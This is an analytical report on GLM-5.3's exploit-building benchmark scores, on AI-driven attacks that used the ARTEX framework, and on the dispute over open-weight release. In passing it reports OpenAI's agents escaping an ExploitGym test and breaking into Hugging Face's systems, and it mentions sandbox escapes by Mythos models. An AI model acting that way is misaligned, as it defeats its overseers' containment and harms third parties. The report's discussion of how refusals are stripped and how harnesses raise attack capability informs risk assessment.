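GLM-5.3's scores in the tests so far range from 4% to 84.5%, and it looks level with its rivals in some tests and far behind in others. The table compares the main results. Z.ai's figures come from its *GLM-5.3* model card. Vonk reports the results from Anthropic and CAISI, 日本時事新聞 reports those from the Japanese institute, and Pogorelec reports Irregular's result for GLM-5.3.

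| Tester | What counted | GLM-5.3 | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | CyberGym: triggering a flaw the model has a description of | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench: milestones reached | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Z.ai | ExploitGym: complete exploits in two hours | 105 of 869 | Mythos 5: 181 of 869 |
| CAISI | ExploitBench: milestones, best of three attempts | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
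| CAISI | ExploitGym: best of three attempts | 9.4% | Best US model: 44.4% |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench: complete exploits per attempt | 12.2% | Mythos Preview: 13.7% |
| Anthropic | Binary Exploitation: taking control of the program | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench: milestones, one attempt | 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.8: 32.6% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench: complete exploits, one attempt | 7 of 41 | Claude Opus 4.8: at most 1 of 41 |
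| Irregular | Network attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 |

Only Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. The other evaluators compared it with newer and stronger models or, in Japan's case, with a model weaker at building exploits. Much of the apparent disagreement about GLM-5.3 comes from these different comparisons.

### 12%, 54% and 61% on the same benchmark

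GLM-5.3's own score on ExploitBench varies from 12.2% to 61.1%, which the choice of rival can't explain. The main reason, as Vonk points out, is that Anthropic counts complete exploits per attempt, while CAISI gives partial credit and takes the best of three attempts.

The Japanese test shows how much partial credit matters, because the same run can be scored with or without it. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for 7 of the 41 flaws (17%), but averaged 8.34 out of 16 points (52.1%). A complete exploit earns all 16 points, so those seven account for 112 of its roughly 342 points. The other 230 came from the 34 flaws it didn't fully exploit, an average of nearly seven points each. Reaching the flawed code and triggering the flaw can earn at most five points, so on many of those flaws GLM-5.3 must also have gained some control inside V8's sandbox.

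Z.ai's 54.4% is so close to the Japanese 52.1% that Z.ai probably also scored single attempts, or averaged several.

CAISI's score gets a further boost from the best-of-three rule. Suppose GLM-5.3 completes an exploit in 12.2% of attempts, as Anthropic found. If the attempts are independent and all the flaws are equally hard, its chance of at least one success in three attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.122)³ ≈ 0.32

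Complete exploits would then supply about 32 of CAISI's 61 points. The other 29 would have to come from partial credit.

But the successes are probably concentrated on the easier flaws. In the extreme case, where GLM-5.3 always exploits some flaws and never the others, it exploits no more flaws in three attempts than in one, and the figure stays at 12%. Complete exploits therefore supply between 12 and 32 of the 61 points, assuming that GLM-5.3 succeeded as often in CAISI's test as in Anthropic's. Partial credit supplies the rest, about half to four-fifths of the score.

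A few more completed flaws could explain the remaining gap between CAISI's 61.1% and the two scores just above 50%. Completing a flaw on which GLM-5.3 would otherwise have earned seven points adds about 1.4 percentage points to its overall score. About five more such completions would account for the difference between CAISI's score and Z.ai's, and about seven would account for the difference between CAISI's score and the Japanese one. Fewer would be enough if the extra attempts also got further on other flaws.

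Comparing scores calculated under different rules can reverse the ranking. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 out of 16 points across its attempts on ExploitBench in May, or about 60%. GLM-5.3's score of 61.1% from CAISI looks slightly better, but it is a best-of-three result rather than an average.

Mythos Preview's best-of-three score is very unlikely to be below its average of 60%. Lee and Brumley published the number of flaws on which it reached each stage, and those counts limit the score to about 72%. GLM-5.3's 61.1% is near the bottom of that range. On averages or single attempts, Mythos Preview leads with 60%, against 52% to 54% for GLM-5.3.

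### Time limits and software

ExploitBench gives every model the same basic tools for running commands, editing files and submitting work, but testers can change how long a run lasts and which software passes messages to the model. Lee and Brumley allowed 300 turns, as did the Japanese institute. Anthropic probably used different conditions in September, since Mythos Preview succeeded about half as often as it had in May.

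These choices can matter more than the difference between two models. GLM-5.3 scored 3.8% in the Japanese institute's first run and 52.1% after the institute changed three settings.

*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (November 2026) found a similar effect with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, another open-weight model. The researchers tested it on 21 ExploitBench flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited. MiMo's best-of-three score was 32.4% when each run ended as soon as the model stopped on its own. With the same weights, it scored 67.0% when the software kept it going for up to 2,000 turns and managed its notes differently.

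Extra time alone helped less. MiMo scored 53.3% when the software kept it working but used ordinary summaries of its progress. The other model in the study gained an average of 1.57 milestones per run between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600.

Different test settings may also explain why CAISI's ExploitGym score for GLM-5.3 was lower than Z.ai's, even though CAISI counted the best of three attempts. Cheng and colleagues report that the standard version of ExploitGym allows two hours per task and turns off some of the targets' defences. If CAISI left those defences on, its version was harder.

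### Equal to Mythos Preview at complete exploits?

Readers could take "Mythos-class" in Ahmed's headline about GLM-5.3 in at least four ways. It could mean that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, or as good as the best model of September 2026. It could also mean that an ordinary attacker could do as much with GLM-5.3 as with Mythos Preview.

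The first meaning is closest to what Anthropic claimed, and the evidence mostly supports it. In Anthropic's ExploitBench test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 89% as often as Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other results suggest a bigger gap. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview completed 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks within two hours, or 17.5%. In Z.ai's test, GLM-5.3 completed 12.1% of a slightly smaller set, about 70% of Mythos Preview's rate. That difference is too big to be due to chance if the conditions were the same, but Z.ai partly estimated its running times. Mythos Preview's total rises to 226 when it includes exploits that used a different flaw from the intended one. If Z.ai counted such exploits too, GLM-5.3 succeeded only about half as often as Mythos Preview.

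Results on ExploitBench under its original rules are similar. GLM-5.3 completed 17% of its attempts in the Japanese test, and Mythos Preview completed between 24% and 36% in May. GLM-5.3 therefore succeeded about 50% to 70% as often, though 41 attempts are too few to rule out equal success rates.

Anthropic's test has the advantage that one tester ran both models, presumably under the same conditions. The other comparisons combine results from different testers, but Mythos Preview performed nearer its best in them. Together, they suggest that GLM-5.3 is somewhat worse than Mythos Preview and that "nearly as often" is plausible but generous. GLM-5.3 is still far ahead of the previous generation. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 15 ExploitGym tasks using the intended flaw.

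All the exploit tests in the table use open-source software. Anthropic says Mythos Preview has also built eight full exploit chains from 21 security patches for the core of Windows, without access to the source code. GLM-5.3 might do much worse on closed-source software, so roughly equal results on open-source software don't show that the two models are equally capable in general.

### Equal to Mythos 5 at finding flaws?

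Z.ai's own results make it easy to read the comparison this way. The model card calls GLM-5.3 "state of the art on CyberGym for vulnerability discovery", and the model scores slightly higher than Mythos 5 on that benchmark.

CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw, so calling the task "discovery" overstates it. The test also has little room left to separate strong models, so GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview could differ in ability more than their scores show. Either model may also have memorized some of the code.

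The evidence therefore supports the claim that the two models are equal on CyberGym, but little beyond that. A better test would have both models search code too recent to be in either model's training data, without hints, and have people count the genuine flaws each one found. GLM-5.3 might do well on such a test, since it found previously unknown flaws during Anthropic's browser session.

### Equal to the best model of September 2026?

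Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, not with the best US model in CAISI's assessment. That model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which means it completed an exploit for each of the 41 flaws in at least one of three attempts. Mythos Preview completed exploits for 18 in Lee and Brumley's main test in May.

CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic were right, because Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four months and one week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Vonk, however, presents the estimate as a number that "suits Anthropic less".

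Mythos Preview was more than five months old when CAISI published its assessment, and it was no longer the leading model. Fasano and colleagues date it to "five months ago". Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with that April model, while CAISI compared it with the frontier, which advances as new models are released. The two findings conflict only if "Mythos" means the best model available at the time.

The two findings could be compatible even if both are slightly off. If GLM-5.3 is somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, its lag is probably a little longer than four months. CAISI's method isn't precise enough to rule that out.

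### Equal in an ordinary attacker's hands?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so ordinary attackers could not use it. GLM-5.3 is therefore more useful to them, regardless of which model is better. It is harder to say whether someone with little training could do as much with GLM-5.3 as with Mythos Preview if both were free to download.

The tests in the table don't show whether GLM-5.3 needs more guidance than Mythos Preview, because professional testers controlled the model in all of them. Giving GLM-5.3 to engineers without security training, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April, would show whether it does.

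Building the exploit is only one part of an attack, but Anthropic writes that scarce expertise has historically limited this step the most, so a model that makes it easy could still matter a great deal. Running GLM-5.3 also requires data-centre hardware, though Vonk reckons that for an attacker this barrier amounts to "a rental bill".

An ordinary attacker may not need a model as good as Mythos Preview. In July, UK AISI and CAISI judged that Kimi K3, which never completed an exploit on ExploitBench, could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The institutes warned that their simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately left open. But if Kimi K3 is good enough to attack a badly maintained office network, GLM-5.3's extra skill matters most against well-defended software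 such as browsers. Beginners are also most likely to lack the other skills they need when they attack those targets.

The evidence doesn't settle whether GLM-5.3 is "Mythos-class" in this fourth sense. The model surely makes exploits easier to get, but how much more an untrained person can achieve with it depends on things that benchmarks don't measure.

### How the comparison has aged

The closed models have moved on since September. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported on 10 November that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 and said it was better at finding vulnerabilities. (The "sandbox escapes" are cases of the model getting out of its own test environment, so having fewer of them doesn't mean it is worse at attacking software.)

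Some open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, are newer than GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October, but may no longer be. A newer model that is better overall isn't necessarily better at exploits, because hacking skill depends partly on what a developer trains for.

CAISI's four-month estimate was for one model at one time, so it can't be applied to December. The comparison with Mythos Preview stays valid longer because both models' weights are fixed, but people can keep improving the software around a downloaded model without Z.ai's help. If those improvements help GLM-5.3 as they helped MiMo, its September scores will understate what it can do later.

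"Mythos-class" has also become more ambiguous. A reader in December could reasonably take it to mean Mythos 5.2, which is seven months newer than the model Anthropic used in its comparison. "Close to Mythos Preview, from April 2026" is much harder to misread.

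## Attacks and defence since the release

AI-assisted attacks have become much more common since September, but as of early December nobody appears to have publicly traced a serious one to GLM-5.3. The models that investigators have identified in these attacks have mostly come from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

### Lambert's case that little had changed

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that people had exaggerated the danger. GLM-5.3's weights had then been public for less than six weeks. Lambert accepted that the model had reached the level of ability that made Mythos Preview so worrying, but he saw little public evidence that much had changed. Even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought a leak would have caused more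 incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than creating a new kind of danger.

Lambert was answering stronger warnings than the one in Anthropic's September analysis. His 30 October follow-up, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), cites the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Lambert reads such warnings as a testable prediction that today's open-weight models will cripple computer systems on an unprecedented scale. In Anthropic's analysis, Fasano and colleagues claimed only that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious people can do, which could be true even if none of them had used it yet.

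The main weakness of Lambert's argument is that six weeks is too short for attackers to set up a new model, victims to notice a break-in, and investigators to publish. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The rise had probably begun when Lambert wrote, but the public evidence came later.

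A quiet September is also weak evidence of what a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have done. Defenders had nearly five months between Mythos Preview's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and they used that time to find and fix many flaws. GLM-5.3 is also probably somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview.

Donweb's *GLM-5.3* notes that Lambert admitted having a lot to learn about cybersecurity and expected the true answer to take years. The week before 30 October brought so many disclosures of critical flaws, including one called PHP2Shell, that people were calling it "Black October". By the 30th, Lambert still largely stood by his essay, but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a period of expensive, forced changes to how companies handle software.

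### The rise in attacks

The NCSC's report came on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the centre blamed the rise on widely available hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks are programs that let a language model carry out an attack step by step. The resellers sell illicit access to models that run on a company's servers, including closed ones in some cases. The article doesn't name GLM-5.3 or any other model.

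The NCSC said the framework getting the most attention was ARTEX. A Chinese security engineer published it in July or August as a tool for penetration testing, in which companies pay people to attack their systems and find weaknesses. ARTEX works with almost any language model. The user describes a goal in words, and the model turns it into commands and runs them.

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the alert, dates malicious use to August at the latest. The alert describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) adds that ARTEX was implicated in attacks on Japanese financial institutions, and that the attacks caused national scandals in both countries. In another case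 in the FBI's alert, attackers compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

The best-documented campaign is one that the security company CrowdStrike attributes to Vapor Panda, a hacking group it links to China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says that the group used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Starting on 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations within 11 days, many of them foreign ministries and other government bodies. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), a German account of the report, adds that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a successful break-in at nine of them, under 5% of the targets, though there may have been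 other break-ins that CrowdStrike couldn't see. Vapor Panda has existed since 2021, and CrowdStrike thinks it adopted ARTEX to break into more places faster rather than to pursue new aims.

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to AI attack frameworks in general. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that attackers had been using them against governments, police and critical infrastructure since at least October. People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. The FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents, so its notice is evidence that such attacks are happening but not of how fast they are increasing. The notice focuses on the frameworks rather than any particular model.

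These reports fit Lambert's "acceleration" better than his statement that little had changed. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new, and that the frameworks gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. But attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

### Did GLM-5.3 contribute?

The most direct evidence of which models the attackers use comes from ARTEX systems they control. Greig reports that the FBI found Chinese models to be the most common on these systems, with DeepSeek's Flash models far ahead. The FBI said they were popular because they are reasonably capable, are cheap, and don't visibly resist requests presented as penetration testing. It mentioned GLM only as one of the model families that ARTEX can use, alongside Claude and GPT, and didn't say which version of GLM, if any, it had found.

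Attackers may not need GLM-5.3. Its big improvement over earlier open-weight models was in building exploits, but the NCSC's examples of what AI now finds in minutes are a forgotten key and an unprotected interface between programs. An attacker can find weaknesses like these by checking many systems until one is open, without having to break through a defence, and a cheap model is enough for that.

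This also helps reconcile two statements by the NCSC. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that companies were uncovering far more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. By 24 November, the centre was describing a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both can be true if the extra attacks mostly used long-known weaknesses instead of newly discovered ones. It's also possible that reports arriving in November changed the centre's view.

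The timing points more to ARTEX than to GLM-5.3. ARTEX's developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, after reports of misuse, but copies kept circulating. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the public internet at some point between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. If GLM-5.3 had been the main cause, one might expect ARTEX use to have taken off in September, soon after Z.ai released the weights. This is weak evidence, because attackers could have taken a few weeks to adopt the model.

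The control panels are also an imperfect measure of attacks, because researchers and legitimate testers run some of them and careful attackers hide theirs. In *ARTEX*, written for the internet-scanning company Censys, Lake (2026) found 1,465 machines with exposed panels in early November. That is far fewer than 8,427, probably partly because the larger figure covers almost six months and includes panels that have since gone offline.

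### Why attacks are hard to trace to a model

The developer of a closed model may have a record of a misuser's account, requests and the model's replies, which it can match to a known break-in before publishing what it finds. Only the user has that record if they run GLM-5.3 on their own machine. The victim sees the commands that reached its network, but these might look much the same whichever model ARTEX was using.

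This makes one of Lambert's better points hard to interpret. According to Donweb, he observed that public information links most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models, not open ones. Attackers may have preferred closed models. But the companies that run closed models are also the best placed to detect misuse, so their models would dominate the public record even if attackers used both kinds equally.

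Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) explains that CrowdStrike could identify DeepSeek because the attackers mistakenly left the server directing the attack intermittently open to outsiders. This let CrowdStrike recover transcripts of what the AI agents had done. The transcripts are strong evidence about this one case, but more careful groups might use different models.

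The transcripts on such a server could also leave out GLM-5.3's contribution completely. An attacker could build an exploit with GLM-5.3 on a private machine, then have a cheaper model use it through ARTEX, and the transcripts would show only the cheaper model. GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building exploits, so its influence would probably be hardest to see in cases like this.

AI can just as easily be blamed for problems it didn't cause. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, several large American banks and US air traffic within days of the FBI's first alert. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking any of them to ARTEX, and technical faults explained several. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) compares the situation to the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Its list of recent trouble includes a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency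 exchange Binance, but also a halt to US flights that it attributes to a router upgrade. The list can't show how much of the damage came from AI, let alone from GLM-5.3.

### What evidence would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a large sample of attackers' systems from before and after 28 August, with the exact model recorded for each. If attacks had doubled and a tenth of all attacks now used GLM-5.3, the model would directly account for at most a fifth of the increase, and for less if some of those attackers would otherwise have used DeepSeek.

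They would also have had other options. Greig reports that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal the keys that give access to AI models, then using the stolen access to search for more keys. A group like that can run a closed model at someone else's expense. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was also out by 25 October, when Lambert (2026) asked in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* whether he had been wrong, so it is another possible cause of any later increase.

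It would also be more likely that attackers were using GLM-5.3 if criminals who had never built their own exploits began attacking browsers, or if attacks on open-source software began to follow within hours of a published fix. Other models can help with such attacks too, so investigators would still need logs or transcripts to be confident that GLM-5.3 was used. Z.ai and the cloud companies that host the model could provide some of these by publishing the misuse they detect, but that wouldn't cover misuse of private copies.

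### Finding and fixing flaws

There is little public evidence of GLM-5.3's use in defence either. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that Z.ai had reported 2,436 vulnerabilities before the release. Since then, the clearest examples come from researchers who were testing the model's ability to attack. The browser's maintainer could fix the flaws from Anthropic's session, and Firefox's developer could shorten the delay that Epoch AI's attacks exploited between publishing a fix and delivering it.

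A company can run GLM-5.3 on its own code while keeping the code private, which is a good reason to choose a downloadable model, and it has little reason to announce what it finds. Counting public examples therefore underestimates defensive use, perhaps by a lot, for much the same reason that it underestimates attacks.

AI in general has sped up the repair of software flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but didn't say how much open-weight models had contributed.

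Record numbers of fixes should make software safer in the long run. But attackers can study each fix to find the flaw it repairs and exploit it on systems that haven't been updated, and system administrators have more updates to install. An organisation that takes a month to install them could be worse off for a while.

Defenders also can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that this would probably lead to more AI-enabled attacks, because autonomous defensive systems were not mature enough to rely on. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake can usually try again elsewhere, but a defender's agent can disrupt the service it is meant to protect, for example by wrongly shutting down a hospital's booking system.

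Still, the NCSC said that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. That means ordinary work such as removing old keys and protecting every system reachable from the internet. The agents also try so many things that their attacks are easy to detect, though the centre warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

An intruder can gain privileged access in under three hours, so an alarm at midnight comes too late if nobody reads it until morning. The FBI also warned that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services, so a careful company can still be exposed through a partner's systems.

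The NCSC's reassurance applies to the attacks it has seen, which used known weaknesses. Installing updates promptly can't protect a company against flaws that nobody has fixed, like those GLM-5.3 found during Anthropic's browser session. The company then depends on its other defences, such as limiting what each machine can reach and watching for unusual activity.

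## The dispute over releasing such models openly

Anthropic's analysis recommended, among other things, government testing of GLM-5.3's successors. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic had expected the ability to build complete exploits to spread to many other models, and that such models "have now arrived". Nobody can recall GLM-5.3, but a government that tests the next model early enough can still warn defenders or try to persuade the developer to delay its release. There may be little time for this, since Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, said in June that the company would probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year, according to Axios.

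CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights, too late to influence the release. Testing a successor before release would probably require Z.ai's cooperation, and a Chinese company may not want to give unreleased weights to a US agency. CAISI could instead test the model through Z.ai's service, as it could have done with GLM-5.3 from mid-August, but Z.ai's screening might block part of the test.

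A badly run test could be worse than none. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored below its predecessor because of the test's settings. Officials who had only that result before the release might have called the model harmless. Officials would also need to test the model with its refusals removed, since attackers can remove them.

### The case for restriction

On 17 August, before the weights were public, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman posted a link to the GLM-5.3 announcement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that he warned in the post that open-weight models able to hack about as well as the best closed ones would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Attacks accelerated that autumn, though nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 was a cause.

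Joshua Saxe had already made a broader argument about the previous model in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He thinks most cybercriminals aren't held back by any single hard task, such as building an exploit. They would gain more from a private assistant that helps with every stage of an attack and never refuses. One person could then supervise several teams of hacking agents at once.

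If Saxe is right, GLM-5.3's exploit scores matter less than Anthropic suggests, and restricting only models as capable as Mythos Preview would come too late. The attacks since September fit his view fairly well, because the models found on attackers' systems were mostly cheap DeepSeek models.

The argument from permanence doesn't depend on who is right about that. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but can't take them back once they are out. This is a reason to wait when the danger is uncertain. But while the developer waits, flaws that outside defenders would have found with the model go unfixed. Some of the uncertainty may also remain as long as the model is closed, since much of the evidence about how criminals use open models comes from models already released.

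Better refusals in an open model wouldn't do much to stop attackers, since users can remove them. A developer that wants to deny attackers a dangerous skill therefore has to keep it out of the model or not release the weights.

The other main argument is that attackers benefit sooner. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as the model has built an exploit for it, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and get everyone to install it. If defenders fix a tenth of the remaining known flaws each month, another four months of restricted access would reduce the number left by about a third. That gain depends on people having time to do the repairs, and some maintainers were already asking Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

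Anthropic never expected the restriction to last. Logan Graham, who leads its team for testing dangerous abilities, told WIRED that people should prepare for such abilities to be widely available in 6, 12 or 24 months (*'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*). GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months later.

Restricting access also doesn't prevent all misuse by outsiders. Saxe points to an AI-run espionage campaign, documented by Anthropic, in which the attackers used Claude, although Anthropic could at least close the accounts involved. Nor does restricting access prevent accidents at the company that made the model. A few weeks before Brockman's post, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test on ExploitGym and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts GLM-5.3's weights.

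Some people doubt the danger is as great as these warnings suggest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that early tests of other open-weight models suggest "the alarm may exceed the threat", because Kimi K3 never ran code of the attacker's choice on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 has since done so in the Japanese test, so that evidence doesn't apply to it. Lambert's argument that little had changed by early October is stronger, but it predates the clearest reports of a rise in attacks.

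### The case for open release

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models and organised a public letter in support of them. Many of the same arguments apply to publishing GLM-5.3, though supporting open models in general does not mean endorsing Z.ai's decision.

Z.ai argued in August that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, was small. According to Just Security, it began with 11 founding partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple and Google, and 40 other organisations. The June expansion brought the total to roughly 200. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, so it did not help only large companies. But a hospital or a town council was unlikely to be among the participants.

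People outside the programme had alternatives to Mythos Preview. According to WIRED, researchers could already use earlier models to find flaws and build exploits if they improved the software around them. In June, Axios reported that the security company Aisle claimed its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests. GLM-5.3 is therefore most useful to defenders who can't afford such a system or don't have the staff to build one.

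GLM-5.3 is also cheap to run. On a general index of AI ability from the company Artificial Analysis, it cost $0.68 per task at its highest setting, while Claude Opus 5 cost $2.34 and scored only three points higher. A team that wants to scan all its code every week may be able to afford GLM-5.3 but not Opus 5, though attackers get the same low price.

Open models can also help defenders investigate attacks. According to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Hugging Face's staff used an open model to analyse what OpenAI's agents had done in the July break-in, because their questions triggered the security filters on closed models.

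But this happened before GLM-5.3 existed, so a less capable open model was enough. The case supports having open models available to defenders, though not necessarily ones that can build browser exploits. Developers of closed models could also approve security staff in advance, so that the filters don't block them in an emergency. That would work for companies that register before they are attacked, but the smallest companies often won't register in time.

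The second main argument is about power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change said the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power and to treat the technology as a public good. Customers have a more practical version of this worry. After Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide in June, *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reported concerns about whether people could rely on American AI providers.

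Nobody can withdraw a copy of GLM-5.3 that a company has already downloaded. This makes the model dependable but also makes its release dangerous, and there is no obvious way to keep the benefit without the danger.

Users of an open-weight model can't see how it was made, so they still depend on its developer in that respect. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes a researcher named Landay, who warns that the weights alone don't show what data went into a model and that the model might send users' data elsewhere. A company can prevent such transfers by running the model on machines without internet access. Hidden weaknesses from training, such as a tendency to miss certain flaws, are harder to rule out.

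Open release also helps researchers, and much of what outsiders know about GLM-5.3 comes from people who could run it as they liked. The Japanese institute could change the settings and rerun the test, and researchers could look for signs that the model thinks about its own training. They would need the developer's permission to work this way with a closed model.

Supporters of open release often compare open models to Linux, which a large community examines and repairs. A community can find problems in an open model too, but releasing a fix helps less. Most Linux users want to install fixes, but people who misuse a model will keep the old version.

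The last argument is that a ban in one country doesn't bind another. An August 2026 article in Fortune argued that banning open-weight models would hurt the United States more than China, because American companies would pay more for AI than their foreign competitors. A US ban wouldn't stop Z.ai from publishing weights or a criminal abroad from downloading them, so it would mainly affect people who obey US law, including defenders.

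This is a good argument against one country acting alone, but it doesn't show that restriction is hopeless. Few companies can train a model like GLM-5.3, and the two open-weight models closest to the frontier this summer, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, were Chinese. A rule in China, or an agreement between China and the United States, would cover most of the developers that matter now. Either would get harder to enforce as training became cheaper.

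### Between open and closed

According to the MIT Technology Review summary, many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more widely available as evidence of its safety builds. Z.ai's two-week delay was a brief version of this.

If the closed stage is meant to let maintainers fix the flaws that the model has already found, the usual 90 days before disclosure would be a natural minimum. Counted from Z.ai's announcement, that would have moved the release of GLM-5.3's weights from late August to 12 November. Small security teams would have waited 11 weeks longer for the model, unless Z.ai had let them use it on its own servers, where the company could screen requests. That delay seems small compared with the benefit of extra time to fix more than 2,000 undisclosed flaws, though much of the benefit would have been lost if another lab had released a similar model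 in the meantime.

Researchers are also trying to build safety into open models. One approach is to leave harmful material out of the training data, and another is to make the model resist later changes to its weights. A recent preprint found that no current method for resisting such changes withstands every attack.

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training is probably harder for hacking than for subjects such as biological weapons. Building an exploit uses much the same knowledge as ordinary programming, and Anthropic says Mythos Preview became good at it without being explicitly trained to do it. But Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, so it could leave that training out of a public version and keep the full model on its own servers. The public version would also be worse at finding bugs, and another developer could add the training back, though that takes more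 skill and computing power than removing the model's refusals.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones threaten that business. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes an investor who expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, with perhaps the other 5% going to OpenAI or Anthropic. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said that models that can cost up to 50 times less are good enough for many routine tasks. Anthropic would benefit if governments restricted open models or customers became afraid of them.

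The timing adds to the suspicion. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in late October, about four weeks after it published its analysis (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #192*). Anthropic had not signed Huang's letter when Fortune's article appeared. Fortune also reported that Anthropic used to complain mainly about intellectual property theft and now says its main concern is safety.

A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check the results, but it doesn't make them wrong. Anthropic also has a motive not to exaggerate, because telling customers that a free model is nearly as good as Mythos Preview at something difficult could encourage them to try it. Companies on the other side of the dispute have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that companies need to run open models themselves, and Z.ai can earn money from subscriptions and paid access while giving away the weights.

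Other testers have confirmed some of Anthropic's findings but not all of them:

| Anthropic's finding | What others have found |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits | Japan's AI Safety Institute and Epoch AI both got it to do so |
| It succeeds nearly as often as Mythos Preview | Only Anthropic has compared the two directly, and indirect comparisons suggest a somewhat bigger gap |
| Its refusals offer little protection | CAISI says users can get around any open-weight model's safeguards, and Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 network attacks |
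| Simple techniques get past them 64% to 100% of the time | Only Anthropic has reported these rates |

Anthropic's interest is most likely to have affected its wording, such as "lax safeguards", and choices that outsiders can't easily check, such as which sessions to describe. It is less likely to have affected the exploit counts, which a program produced.

### How China has responded

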